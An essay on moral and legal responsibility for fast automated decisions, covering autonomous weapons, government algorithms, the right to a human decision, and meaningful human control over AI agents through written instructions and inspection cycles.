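Military commanders have long had to answer for things they could not control at the time. Filler argued in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) that military AI intensifies old problems but creates no new moral category. The telegraph, the radio and the intercontinental missile also left commanders less time to decide and made them delegate authority in advance.

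Filler compares the commander of an AI system to the captain of an American warship, who is responsible for a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin. Filler says the navy removes such captains when they have failed to build a crew that can act responsibly without constant supervision. Likewise, a commander who authorises a machine to attack certain kinds of target within set limits remains responsible for the attacks she has delegated to it.

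The comparison has a weakness. The sleeping captain left a trained officer on watch, who could have noticed the danger, woken her, and later explained himself to an inquiry. A machine might also notice the danger and wake her, but it cannot take the officer's share of the blame.

Filler's conclusion is also less reassuring than it first appears, because it bars commanders from using a system that they cannot reliably understand in the setting where they mean to use it. If they cannot explain when it is reliable and when it is not, they have not earned the authority to delegate killing to it. The old standard therefore applies to fast weapons, but some of them may fail it, which is one of the outcomes that follow from the argument from human pace.

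Filler also warns that a commander who rejects a more accurate machine for the sake of moral safety accepts avoidable harm. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller makes this comparison between people and machines central to his defence of autonomous weapons in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He quotes Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, who held that a human should "decide afresh" each time whether to use force. Heller objects that critics like Heyns compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his fear and anger, and does what he intends. Psychologists have found that real people are much less reliable, especially in danger.

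In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic reply that critics know soldiers are flawed. They argue that the laws of war presuppose flawed human beings who understand what it is to kill, and that machines lack this understanding. They also accuse Heller of idealising machines. His evidence includes one company's claim that its system recognises objects with 94.78% accuracy and a promotional video for a scanner that looks for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls, but neither is a good guide to how a weapon would perform on a battlefield.

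Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, agrees that companies exaggerate, but says his argument does not depend on any fixed level of accuracy. He would allow an autonomous weapon only where a state can show that it obeys the laws of war at least as well as soldiers would. He thinks states may be able to show this fairly soon at sea and in the air, but perhaps never in dense cities. If they never can, he says, he will gladly join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

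Heller's position on accuracy seems more reasonable because it leaves the question to tests. But accuracy does not determine who is responsible. A weapon that kills fewer civilians by mistake may still kill some, and their families can ask who made the decision.

Heller answers that people made the decision when they wrote the targeting rules. Schwarz and Renic doubt that programming a machine is the same as deciding to kill in the moment, especially since Heller admits that nobody can know each target beforehand. Heller compares autonomous weapons to "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at a place without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic reply that these soldiers still understand what it means to kill a person.

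Those who make this reply concede more than they seem to intend. If soldiers can take responsibility for killing without knowing whom they will hit, responsibility does not require knowledge of the particular victim. An officer who sets a weapon's limits may understand what killing means as well as the soldiers do.

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, raise an objection that would hold even if weapons outperformed soldiers. People can do more than the law requires, for instance by sparing an enemy they may lawfully shoot. An officer can program some restraint in advance, but not a change of heart at the sight of a particular person. In response to arguments from compassion, Heller argues that soldiers also feel stress and anger, and that these do far more harm than compassion does good.

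### What the expert has and the deployer may lack

Someone who defends the argument from human pace can accept what Klein and colleagues found and still deny that their findings help the deployer of a machine. A fire commander acts quickly on judgement he has spent years acquiring, and he can often explain himself afterwards. The commander at the overpass could say why he had rejected the harness and the strap, and he later realised that he should have tied a rope to the woman's wrists. The deployer may have no skill in the work the machine does, and may be unable to say why it acted as it did.

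Ryle's theory supports this objection. He wrote that a well-regulated clock keeps good time, but people do not call it intelligent, because it meets a standard without applying one. They reserve that word for the people responsible for how well it runs. If fast machines are like clocks, the skill that lets an expert act without deliberating must belong to the people who built or deployed the machines. But Ryle also counted readiness to detect and correct one's own mistakes as a mark of skill, and AI agents that test and repair their own work are less like clocks in that respect.

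Experts cannot always explain their decisions either. One officer in the study was spraying what he thought was the source of a house fire when he noticed that the water was not working as he expected, and that the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He did not know why, but he ordered his crew out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues suggest that the heat, the quiet and the ineffective water did not fit the pattern of the fires he knew.

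The officer could not give his reasons, but he was sensitive to the right signs and the sensitivity was his own, which is roughly what Fischer and Ravizza require for responsibility. A deployer can acquire something similar. A bank manager who has handled loans for years, tests a new system on difficult applications and learns where it goes wrong has trained judgement about the system, if not about every loan it decides. A manager who buys the system only because it is cheap lacks that judgement, and a complete record of the system's calculations would not replace it. Filler likewise distinguishes traceability, which such records provide, from accountability, which requires a person who must answer for the decisions.

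The time available seems to matter less than this kind of judgement. Schwarz and Renic describe work on Project Maven, an American military targeting programme, in which a person may approve up to 80 targets an hour. That allows 45 seconds for each, longer than many of the fire commanders needed. But the commanders could see the fire, gave the orders themselves, and often found out within minutes whether they had been right. Someone who approves targets from a screen may have none of these advantages, and a few more seconds would not provide them.

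The argument from human pace therefore overstates how much time responsible action takes. It is still strong when nobody could have foreseen the harm in enough detail to prevent it, or when the people in charge understand neither the work nor the machine.

The argument also partly holds when the problem is the volume of decisions. Practice made the fire commanders quicker, but it would not have let them attend to thousands of decisions at once. A deployer can answer for thousands of machine decisions through her earlier choices, as long as she could foresee the kind of harm those decisions might do. Harm is hardest to foresee when it builds up slowly, as it did with the Secretary Agent's refusals to students. People who decide by recognition treat a case as typical, and each refusal looked typical, so the head of the research group might never have thought to tell the agent to count them.

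## The proposal to keep some decisions at human pace

People sometimes cannot foresee what a machine will meet, so choices made in advance cannot cover every harm. One response is to keep the existing standard for responsible decisions and make the machine wait for a person. Waiting on every decision would lose most of the benefit of fast machines, so defenders of this response have to identify the decisions that justify the wait and show that a person must make them. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, attempt both for government decisions. They call the decisions they would reserve for people the non-delegable core.

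### Why someone has to be there

Engin and colleagues rest their case on what makes a government's authority legitimate. They do not claim that people decide better than machines, and they leave open how good machines may become. They contrast their view with that of the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. His argument would weaken if machines came to act as compassionate and wise people do.

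Engin and colleagues begin with accountability, which they say requires more than openness to inspection. They are willing to call a system "answerable" if engineers can log its outputs and audit its performance, a much weaker sense of the word than the philosophers use. Accountability also requires someone who bears responsibility for the decision and whom others can punish, remove from office or overrule.

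Engin and colleagues add that authority must be traceable to the people it represents. A civil servant who stops someone's benefit acts for a minister, who answers to parliament, which answers to voters. They hold that only people can authorise one another, so a decision that can be traced only to an algorithm has not been authorised by anyone. Authority can also be traced to the wrong people. Scotland and Wales run their own health services, but the UK Parliament regulates data protection and medical devices, including the AI systems that Scottish and Welsh hospitals use.

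Officials must also be able to answer, perhaps years later, for consequences that nobody could fully anticipate. For example, a government may build its benefits system so thoroughly around one algorithm that later governments cannot remove it.

Engin and colleagues conclude that for some decisions a person must be present "in the act of deciding", and that supervising from a distance or reviewing the output afterwards is not enough. The need for accountability does not establish this alone, because it shows only that someone must answer for a decision. In their own description of older governments, a minister is responsible for every decision made under her authority, and she can have seen very few of them. They could reply that a human official lower down was always present, but voters and parliament hold the minister to account, not the official.

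Engin and colleagues make a better argument for presence when they answer the objection that a system's decisions are already human decisions if people write its rules. They reply that the core consists of decisions for which nobody can write adequate rules beforehand. They draw on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who gives the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule does not settle whether a child may bring an electric toy car, so someone has to consider what the rule is for. When a system handles a case that its rule-writers never imagined, it is hard to say that they decided it. This argument is convincing only where cases differ in ways that the rule-writers could not foresee.

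### Which decisions qualify

A decision belongs to the core if it determines fundamental rights, exercises coercive power, has irreversible consequences, or calls for context-dependent moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. Engin and colleagues mention bail, immigration, welfare eligibility and child protection as areas where governments already use AI and human oversight is becoming nominal. They leave the exact boundary to specialists in each field.

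The core may be too large, because a decision needs to meet only one of the four criteria to belong to it. A speed camera that triggers an automatic fine exercises coercive power, but the speed limit is exact, so it seems unnecessary for an officer to consider each photograph. The driver needs someone to hear her only if she has an unusual excuse, such as an injured neighbour in the back seat. Removing a child from his parents, by contrast, meets all four criteria. The argument from unforeseen cases supports the core best if every decision in it must need contextual judgement, and the other criteria indicate how much is at stake. This smaller core would leave out, for instance, a pension decision that depends only on the applicant's age.

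Engin and colleagues also extend the core to patterns that no single decision reveals. When a social media company removes one post, it rarely threatens anybody's rights, but millions of removals may narrow what a public can discuss. For these patterns, they want an institution that continuously monitors the whole and can correct it, rather than a person in each decision. The students whom the Secretary Agent kept turning away would have needed the same thing. However, this extension weakens their case for presence, because if an institution can be accountable for millions of removals by monitoring them, accountability does not always require a person to be present when a decision is made.

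### The objection from better machines

Some people would meet the demand for oversight by having one AI system review another. Engin and colleagues reply that this lengthens the chain of authority but still doesn't connect it to a person. Their objection holds when the reviewing system makes the final decision, but not when it refers doubtful cases to an official, an arrangement they recommend elsewhere.

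Engin and colleagues think the strongest objection to their proposal is that well-designed algorithms can be more consistent than officials, and easier to inspect and contest. A claimant refused by a tired official may never learn why. If an algorithm had refused her, her lawyer could run it again with one fact changed and see whether the result was different. Engin and colleagues accept this, and even require governments to build systems with these qualities. But they reply that these qualities improve what a system does without determining who answers for it.

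The reply is effective against the appeals to consistency and inspection. A perfectly consistent system can treat everyone equally badly while each official involved blames another. The reply is less effective against the appeal to ease of contesting a decision, because a claimant has to bring her challenge to someone. If that person can overturn the decision and must give reasons for upholding it, then a human being is answerable for it, although only after the machine has acted. Engin and colleagues themselves say that challenges must reach a human authority.

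The remaining dispute is mostly about timing. Timing matters a great deal if the state deports someone to a country where he is in danger, because he may win an appeal too late for it to help him. It also matters when people are too ill or frightened to appeal. It matters much less for a parking fine, because the council can refund it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which Engin and colleagues use as an example, shows how accountability can disappear. The government sent welfare recipients automated notices demanding repayment and progressively removed human review of them. Hundreds of thousands of the debts later turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. But the scheme's basic error was to assume that people had earned their yearly income evenly across the year. An official who asked for payslips could have caught this in individual cases,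 but a lawyer who examined the method before the launch could have prevented all of the unlawful debts. Robodebt is therefore better evidence that someone must be responsible for a system than that someone must be involved in each of its decisions.

Having a person present may also mean less as machines improve. Engin and colleagues describe a paradox in which a system's success makes it harder to second-guess, so officials face growing pressure to defer to it. An official who always agrees with the machine, and has good reason to, adds little. Engin and colleagues answer that institutions must be designed to keep human authority real. They admit that this depends on a culture of challenging machines, but do not specify what that culture would involve. Evidence can partly settle whether the people present really use their own judgment.

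### The right to a human decision

Many people would reserve some decisions for humans to protect the person affected, rather than to keep a government's authority traceable. France put this idea into law in 1978, when it restricted automated profiling in judicial and administrative decisions. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation now gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law, and explicit consent. Under official guidance, token human involvement does not count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

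The EU's rules for platform workers, such as delivery riders who work through an app, are narrower and stricter. Only a human may suspend or terminate a worker's account. In *Should we ban automated decisions?*, Adams-Prassl (2025) prefers targeted bans of this kind because a general ban has to cover fields as different as consumer finance and healthcare. In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), he concludes that the general right has failed on all counts, including accuracy and dignity.

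In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes the fullest case against such a right. The paper mainly discusses government systems that make predictions about people, for instance in bail and welfare cases.

Huq argues that having a machine decide people's fate can be less demeaning than making them appear before an official who airs their faults, ranks them in a few minutes and perhaps takes a dislike to them. Some welfare claimants may well prefer a form on a screen. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to arguments that start from the flaws of human decision-makers, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Both points seem right about some decisions, but Huq's does not help much with weapons. The target of an air strike never meets whoever chose him, so the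 dignity that Renic and Schwarz want to protect depends on whether anyone regarded him as a person before he died, not on how an encounter feels.

Huq takes a harder case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq argues that one should judge a system by all its errors rather than by a single case, and that human reviewers add errors of their own. He cites studies in which probation officers made predictions of reoffending less accurate by overriding a statistical tool. He also notes that after the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines non-binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some places.

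This evidence counts against letting officials replace a good prediction with their own hunch, but it does not show that they are bad at correcting a mistaken record. Taylor only needed someone to notice that the check was wrong about her, which did not require a better prediction of her behaviour.

Huq himself would keep machines out of decisions with an ethical component, which is close to the fourth criterion for the non-delegable core. But the core is supposed to apply no matter what machines can do, while Huq excludes them because he thinks they cannot make such decisions well now or in the foreseeable future. His limit would no longer apply if they became able to. It already looks less secure than it did in 2020, because language models can now discuss moral questions at length.

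### Irreversibility and democratic authority

If the state cannot undo a decision, the person affected loses the usual remedy of an appeal. This is a good reason to wait, but it does not by itself justify waiting for human judgment, because a compulsory pause and a second check by a different system would also reduce the chance of an irreversible mistake. Requiring human judgment needs a further reason, such as the possibility that the person affected has something to say that neither system was built to consider.

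Slowness can also be useful because it limits how much a government can do. Huq observes that automation means each use of state power takes fewer resources, and that keeping people involved in drone strikes might reduce the number of strikes. If that did little harm to the war effort, he thinks there might plausibly be an obligation to keep people involved. Robodebt fits this pattern, since officials working by hand would have struggled to raise so many debts. Huq denies that this gives an individual a right to a human decision, partly because doing less is better for some activities and not others. This is a fair objection to a general right, but it has little force against a rule that slows down only killing or imprisonment.

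Huq finds the argument from democratic authority the hardest to answer. He admits in a footnote that he has no complete reply to the view that the state's legitimacy depends on citizens personally taking part in legal processes, though he does not find it compelling. Engin and colleagues make a related claim about the presence of officials. Error rates cannot refute such claims. Many people who value juries would keep them even if a machine convicted fewer innocent people, because they think citizens should be judged by other citizens.

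Democratic authority can also support handing a decision to an algorithm. Suppose a parliament openly debates whether an algorithm should decide bail, consults the public and votes to allow it. Voters have then authorised the system about as clearly as they authorise anything, and anyone who still objects must argue that voters have no right to give some powers away. That position is respectable, since constitutions often limit what majorities may do, but it needs more than an appeal to what voters have authorised.

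A legal right to a human decision could become established simply because enough people want it, before philosophers settle the moral question. Shany (2023) lists broad political support, moral claims and an analysis of the problem among the things that have justified new human rights in the past. Public support could also fade, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, which sides with Huq, suggests that people may in time call for AI to make government decisions.

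### Geneva and London, November 2026

Decisions to kill meet every criterion for the core, so weapons are an obvious place to require human pace by law. When the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026, many wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to binding rules.

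They did not get their treaty talks. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, and Jurist, a legal news service, reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that the laws of war already cover these weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and that the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will not decide whether it should be binding until after that.

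The Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting defended the result as a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. The outcome says little about whether the case for reserving such decisions is sound, since a few powerful states can block an agreement under a consensus rule however good the arguments for it are. (Whether rival armies can afford to slow down is a separate question.)

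Even a binding treaty might let weapons attack without waiting for human approval. The Red Cross wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. This could mean that a soldier must approve each strike, or only that an officer must set limits on where and when the weapon may attack. Only the first requirement would keep the decision to kill at human pace.

Nine days after the Geneva meeting ended, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". His main worry was that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

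*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

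Burnham's proposal therefore asks only for people on the loop, not for decisions at human pace, despite its slogan. Those people would have to notice trouble in time, and Wiener expected them to fail at this. Britain's AI Security Institute gave little reassurance. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the Institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

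Britain has meanwhile moved away from keeping ordinary decisions at human pace. In Oxford Law Faculty's *The algorithmic boss*, Adams-Prassl says that the country no longer has a general right to a human decision as of January 2026. There is no contradiction, because a government can keep the power to switch off an automated lending system without requiring a person to review each refusal. But that power would do little for someone whose bank has just refused her a loan.

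### What waiting costs

Slowing an automated decision to human pace usually means that someone waits longer for the result. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to use AI in rulings on unemployment benefits. The system would recommend a decision based on the hearing transcript and other evidence, which a human referee would then review and either sign or revise. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

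Suppose 2,000 people are waiting for rulings, and ten referees can each spend 30 hours a week on them. If each ruling takes three hours, the last person waits 20 weeks, but if each takes five minutes, everyone has an answer within a week. Someone who has lost her job may be unable to pay her rent while she waits, and if she loses her flat, a careful ruling in her favour will not get it back. The delay has then done irreversible harm, which the core is supposed to prevent.

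The Nevada plan nominally meets the demand that a person take part in each decision, since a referee signs every ruling. But nobody can read a hearing transcript and weigh the evidence in five minutes. The referee must either rely on the machine's analysis or take longer and keep people waiting. The state could avoid this choice by hiring more referees, but at three hours a ruling, it would need about 200 to clear the same queue in a week. Keeping decisions at human pace therefore depends partly on how much money governments will spend.

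The burden of a delay also depends on what happens during the wait. If the government wants to reclaim an old debt, the person can keep her money until an official decides, so the burden falls mostly on the treasury. If she is applying for money, it falls on her, because she goes without the money while she waits. Making decisions at human pace therefore protects people from the state better than it helps people who need something from it.

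This suggests letting machines approve benefits at once but requiring a person to make any refusal. Huq is sceptical of offering human review only to people who lose, because reviewers may introduce new mistakes and people with bad claims will appeal as well as people with good ones. Here the mistakes seem worth risking, since paying a few people too much is usually less harmful than leaving many unable to pay their rent. But the government would have to be patient in recovering the money, because recovery is a coercive decision and Robodebt shows the harm a state can do by making it at machine speed.

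The public sometimes prefers human judgement even when it produces worse results. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at identifying defective water pipes. Huq reports that in 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and went back to having people choose where to dig, with far less success. As a result, some residents probably had to live with defective pipes for longer.

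Engin and colleagues write that a government also fails the public when it declines to use a capable system that would materially improve people's lives. Yet they say that core decisions must stay with people regardless of what machines can do, so the concession seems not to apply where the stakes are highest. If a human decision about child protection takes three weeks longer than an automated one, some children will spend those weeks with violent parents. Anyone who defends reserving core decisions for people has to say how much of this harm would be too much, or else insist that no amount would be.

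Separating the urgent step from the lasting one can reduce the conflict. A system could pay a provisional benefit immediately and leave the final ruling to a person, or send a social worker to the house tonight and leave the custody decision to a person. This works only if there is a useful first step that people can later undo. The ship's defensive gun has no such step, because it must fire or hold its fire before the captain can decide.

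## The proposal to settle reasons and limits before the machine acts

When a machine has to act before anyone can review the case, people can decide beforehand what it is for, what it must not do and when it must stop and refer the decision to a person. Wiener recommended something similar when he wrote that people had better be sure of the purpose they put into a machine they cannot interrupt. He did not explain how they could tell whether the machine would act on that purpose, or who should be responsible for the harm if it did not. Philosophers have since tried to explain both, mostly by working out what it means to control a machine without operating it.

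### Control without being present

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control", and it won wide support before anyone had defined it precisely. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for it, which they call tracking and tracing. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, since a person who only presses a button whenever a light comes on has hardly any control over what follows. They also deny that a person must always be present when the machine acts.

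A machine tracks people's reasons if different reasons would have made it behave differently. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate with a tennis match. Someone watching a Wimbledon final goes to make coffee when Federer is about to win. While she is away, rain stops play and the BBC shows last year's final, which Federer also won. She returns, sees him serving for the match, and switches off, sure that he is this year's champion. He does go on to win, so her belief is true, but it isn't knowledge, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

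A weapon might likewise hold its fire when there are children near the target, but only because fog has blocked its sensors. It tracks the commander's reasons only if, on a clear day, it would have detected the children and held its fire, but would have fired if they had been soldiers. Babushkina's dog classifier, which relies on the snow in the picture, fails this test even when all its answers are correct. A good record is therefore not enough to show that a machine tracks reasons, because the test also covers cases that have not happened. Engineers can approximate this test by changing one fact in a simulation and checking whether the machine's behaviour changes as it should.

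For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracing requires that the same person, among those who design or use the machine, understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for it. At least one such person is needed. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that commanders will decide when to use it. The commanders accept that the decision is theirs, but they have had too little training and overestimate the weapon. Nobody is then in a position to prevent an accident, even though nobody has bad intentions.

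Meaningful human control does not make a machine's actions good. A commander may know that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and use it anyway to gain an advantage. On this account, she has full control and is therefore guilty.

It also matters which of a person's reasons the machine tracks. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange them on a scale that runs from reasons close to the act, such as the intention to brake now, through plans, such as getting home safely, to the laws and values of a whole society. Their example is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road and drove into it, killing the Tesla's driver. The car responded to his reasons for particular movements, since it would have slowed if he had braked, but not to his plan to arrive alive. It had repeatedly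 warned him to take the wheel, and when he didn't, a better car might have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane.

This distinction helps with the problem of speed. People cannot give a fast machine a new intention for each movement, but they can give it their plans and values in advance, because these change slowly enough.

*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) raises a complication. A machine should track the considerations that actually count for or against an action, not just whatever motivates its owner. But some moral theories hold that these considerations are the same for everyone. If everyone has the same reason to relieve suffering, a machine that tracks this reason does not show whose control it is under. Baum and colleagues reply that many reasons belong to a person because of her role. Everyone may agree that students need supervision, but the head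 of a research group has a special reason to supervise hers. They accept that their account covers only cases where someone has such a role.

### Writing instructions for an agent

A new human secretary learns from colleagues what matters in an office, and her manager can ask whether she sees why. Baum and colleagues argue that nobody can rely on an AI agent to learn in this way, so the person who deploys it should put her reasons in writing. They call the result a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, which for the Secretary Agent might look like this:

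| Content | What it settles | Possible instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and which aim gives way to which | Answer routine messages within a day, but protect my research time first |
| Authorisation boundaries | Which actions, data and people are off limits | Do not send unpublished manuscripts outside the group |
| Considerations | The values and commitments that bear on cases the rules do not settle | Supervising students is a central part of my job |
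| Escalation triggers | When the agent must hand a matter back | Ask me if a message contains a complaint |

She does not have to think of everything, because the instructions are only the start of a cycle. In the specification phase she writes them, perhaps testing a draft on simulated messages. The agent then acts without her. In the inspection phase she compares what it did with what she wanted and revises the instructions for the next round. The cycle adapts the engineer Thomas Sheridan's older account of how people supervise automated equipment, in which the supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the work, intervenes if necessary and learns from the result. Fast, busy machines make monitoring the hardest of these steps, so Baum and colleagues move most of the effort to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. The escalation triggers still bring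 her back while the agent is working, but under conditions she has chosen.

For this to work, the instructions and the technology that carries them out must meet three demands. First, the instructions must be able to express reasons, not just rules. Suppose the group head lets the agent decline unsolicited requests from the media, and an old collaborator who now also writes for a newspaper gets in touch. An agent given only the rule would turn him away, but one that also knew the rule was meant to save her from spending time on strangers could see that this reason doesn't apply. Baum and colleagues draw on the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who holds that a fact can count in favour of an action in one case and against it in another, so no list of rules could be complete.

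Another demand is that she can inspect what the agent did. It must keep enough of a record for her to compare its conduct with her instructions over many actions at once, and in a form she can actually read. A million separate justifications would not do, even if every one was correct. Finally, she must be able to modify the instructions, and the changes must take effect before the agent has done much more work under the old ones. If each change meant retraining the underlying model, the agent might make the same mistake for months after she had spotted it. (Training values into models is a separate proposal; here it is only one way of getting an agent to follow what a person has written, alongside limits on the tools and data it can use.)

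### What inspection would change

The Secretary Agent keeps turning students away, which shows why the cycle needs its last phase. In Baum and colleagues' version, students tend to ask for meetings at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already filled the diary. By honouring those earlier commitments, as most people would want it to, the agent can shut students out without being biased against them.

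For example, suppose the group head has 18 meeting slots a week. Collaborators, journalists and administrators make 20 requests, usually a fortnight ahead. The agent declines five of these as peripheral and accepts 15. Ten students then ask for the three remaining slots, so it turns seven of them away. Over a ten-week term, it refuses 70 of the students' 100 requests but only 50 of the 200 from everyone else.

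If she read all 120 refusals, she would find a sensible explanation for each, usually that the diary was full. She would learn much more from a two-line table showing that the agent refuses 70% of requests from students and 25% of the rest. She might also notice that she never told the agent that supervision mattered, perhaps because it seemed too obvious to mention.

She now has to decide what to do. She could tell the agent to keep seven slots for students until the day before. It would then turn away three students a week instead of seven, but nine other people instead of five. The total would still be twelve, so a report that gave only the number of refusals would show no change. Inspection showed her that the agent's booking order had determined how she divided her time between students and collaborators, though it didn't give her any more time.

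She could also add an escalation trigger that tells the agent to alert her if it refuses more than half of the students' requests over two weeks. If the trigger had been there from the start, it would have gone off after 14 refusals. With seven slots reserved from then on, the agent would have refused students 38 times over the term instead of 70.

However, she can write such a trigger only if she has thought of students as a group worth counting. The agent might be turning away people who work part-time, and she would not see this in a table that sorted requests by job. She could ask for many more tables, but if she compares twenty groups at the usual statistical threshold, she should expect about one to look odd by chance. The people affected may notice sooner, and Baum and colleagues think these people should be able to challenge what the agent does. A student who has been refused four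 times has more reason to ask questions than the group head does. But she sees only her own refusals, so she would need access to the overall figures to know whether they were part of a pattern.

Inspection also comes too late for some harms, so the cycle works best where early mistakes do little lasting harm. In another of their examples, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to six colleagues. Each has a good reason to read it, but together the messages spread confidential work more widely than the group head would have allowed. Although she can offer the students new meetings, she cannot undo this disclosure. She therefore needs a boundary or a trigger for irreversible acts from the first day, such as an instruction to ask before sending the same manuscript to a second person.

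### From precaution to answerability

Suppose her instructions are now as good as anyone could expect, and she inspects and revises them conscientiously. A collaborator's confidential draft still leaks, through a kind of exchange nobody had seen before. She did not control or foresee the message, so on Matthias's view there may be a responsibility gap. Baum and colleagues hold that she must still answer for the leak.

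Baum and colleagues argue that people have obligations to guard against certain harms because of their roles. A driver must guard against collisions, a surgeon against injuring patients, and the group head against leaks of confidential work. Once she has handed her correspondence to an agent, guarding against leaks means writing adequate instructions, inspecting the results and revising. Baum and colleagues then add the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's principle that what people must answer for afterwards depends on what they had to guard against beforehand. They conclude that because the group head had to guard against leaks, she must answer for this one, whether or not she was at fault. They call this strict moral answerability.

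Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that, in general, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type. He illustrates this with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The parents can ask the driver to account for what happened, and it may be enough for him to say that he did his best and failed. But if he shrugged and called it bad luck, he would wrong them again. Kiener explains this with John Gardner's argument that a reason remains after someone fails to act on it. A father who could not take his children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologize. The driver can no longer spare the child, so the next best thing he can do is answer to the parents.

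Strict answerability is milder than strict liability, under which a court can punish someone or make them pay however careful they were. The group head can avoid blame by showing that she took proper care. She can argue that her instructions were right, or admit that they fell short but explain why nobody could have expected better. If she can do neither, for instance because she never looked at the agent's records, blame is appropriate.

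David Shoemaker would object that she has nothing to answer for. In his view people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and someone whose judgement was flawless has nothing to reconsider. He adds that people cannot respond to reasons they had no opportunity to consider, and she had no such opportunity when the agent sent the draft. Baum and colleagues reply that she had one earlier, because her precautions against leaks were already a response to the reasons against leaking.

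The reply is convincing as long as she could have taken precautions against that type of harm. If the harm was so strange that no precaution would have made sense, she had no earlier opportunity to guard against it either. So strict answerability extends derivative responsibility, which rests on an earlier choice, to people who chose well, but it does not cover everything a machine might do.

A more basic doubt is that the lorry driver may owe the parents an explanation only because they don't yet know whether he was careless. If so, his duty would end once an inquiry had cleared him. Kiener thinks it would not, but he admits that his argument isn't conclusive and offers it as the best explanation of how people see such cases. The two views have much the same practical result for someone who deploys an AI agent, because when a draft leaks, outsiders cannot know whether she took care until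 she tells them.

The claim that guarding against harm consists in managing the instructions also seems too strong. The group head could hold an open hour every Thursday that the agent has no control over, which would protect the students better than many revisions to the instructions. She would still be answerable, since she still has the obligation, but the objection suggests that a person who relies entirely on good instructions may not have done enough.

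Other people may be answerable too. If the agent ignored clear instructions, Baum and colleagues would direct the question to the company that supplied it. Kiener lists engineers, testers, compliance staff and interface designers among those who contribute to a crash by a self-driving vehicle, and concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. Each person can be fully answerable, because sharing responsibility with more people does not reduce anyone's own. Baum and colleagues consider deciding whom to ask first a manageable administrative problem, but the difficulty of finding out who was accountable for Robodebt suggests this may be harder than they expect. Baum and colleagues' account also leaves out institutional deployers and agents that negotiate with one another, so it excludes much of what companies do with AI.

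### Luck and the illusion of control

Two group heads might write identical instructions and inspect them equally well, but only one of their agents receives the strange message that leads to a leak. The head whose agent leaked has to face an angry collaborator. Philosophers call this moral luck, in which chance affects how others may judge a person. Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal shifts luck without removing it. Luck now lies in whether a group head's instructions suit the cases that come up. Since being answerable does not imply fault, the unlucky group head owes an explanation but keeps her good name. That seems a tolerable burden for someone who chose to use the agent and benefits from it. Examining instructions before anything goes wrong would be fairer still, since a lucky group head may have been more careless than an unlucky one.

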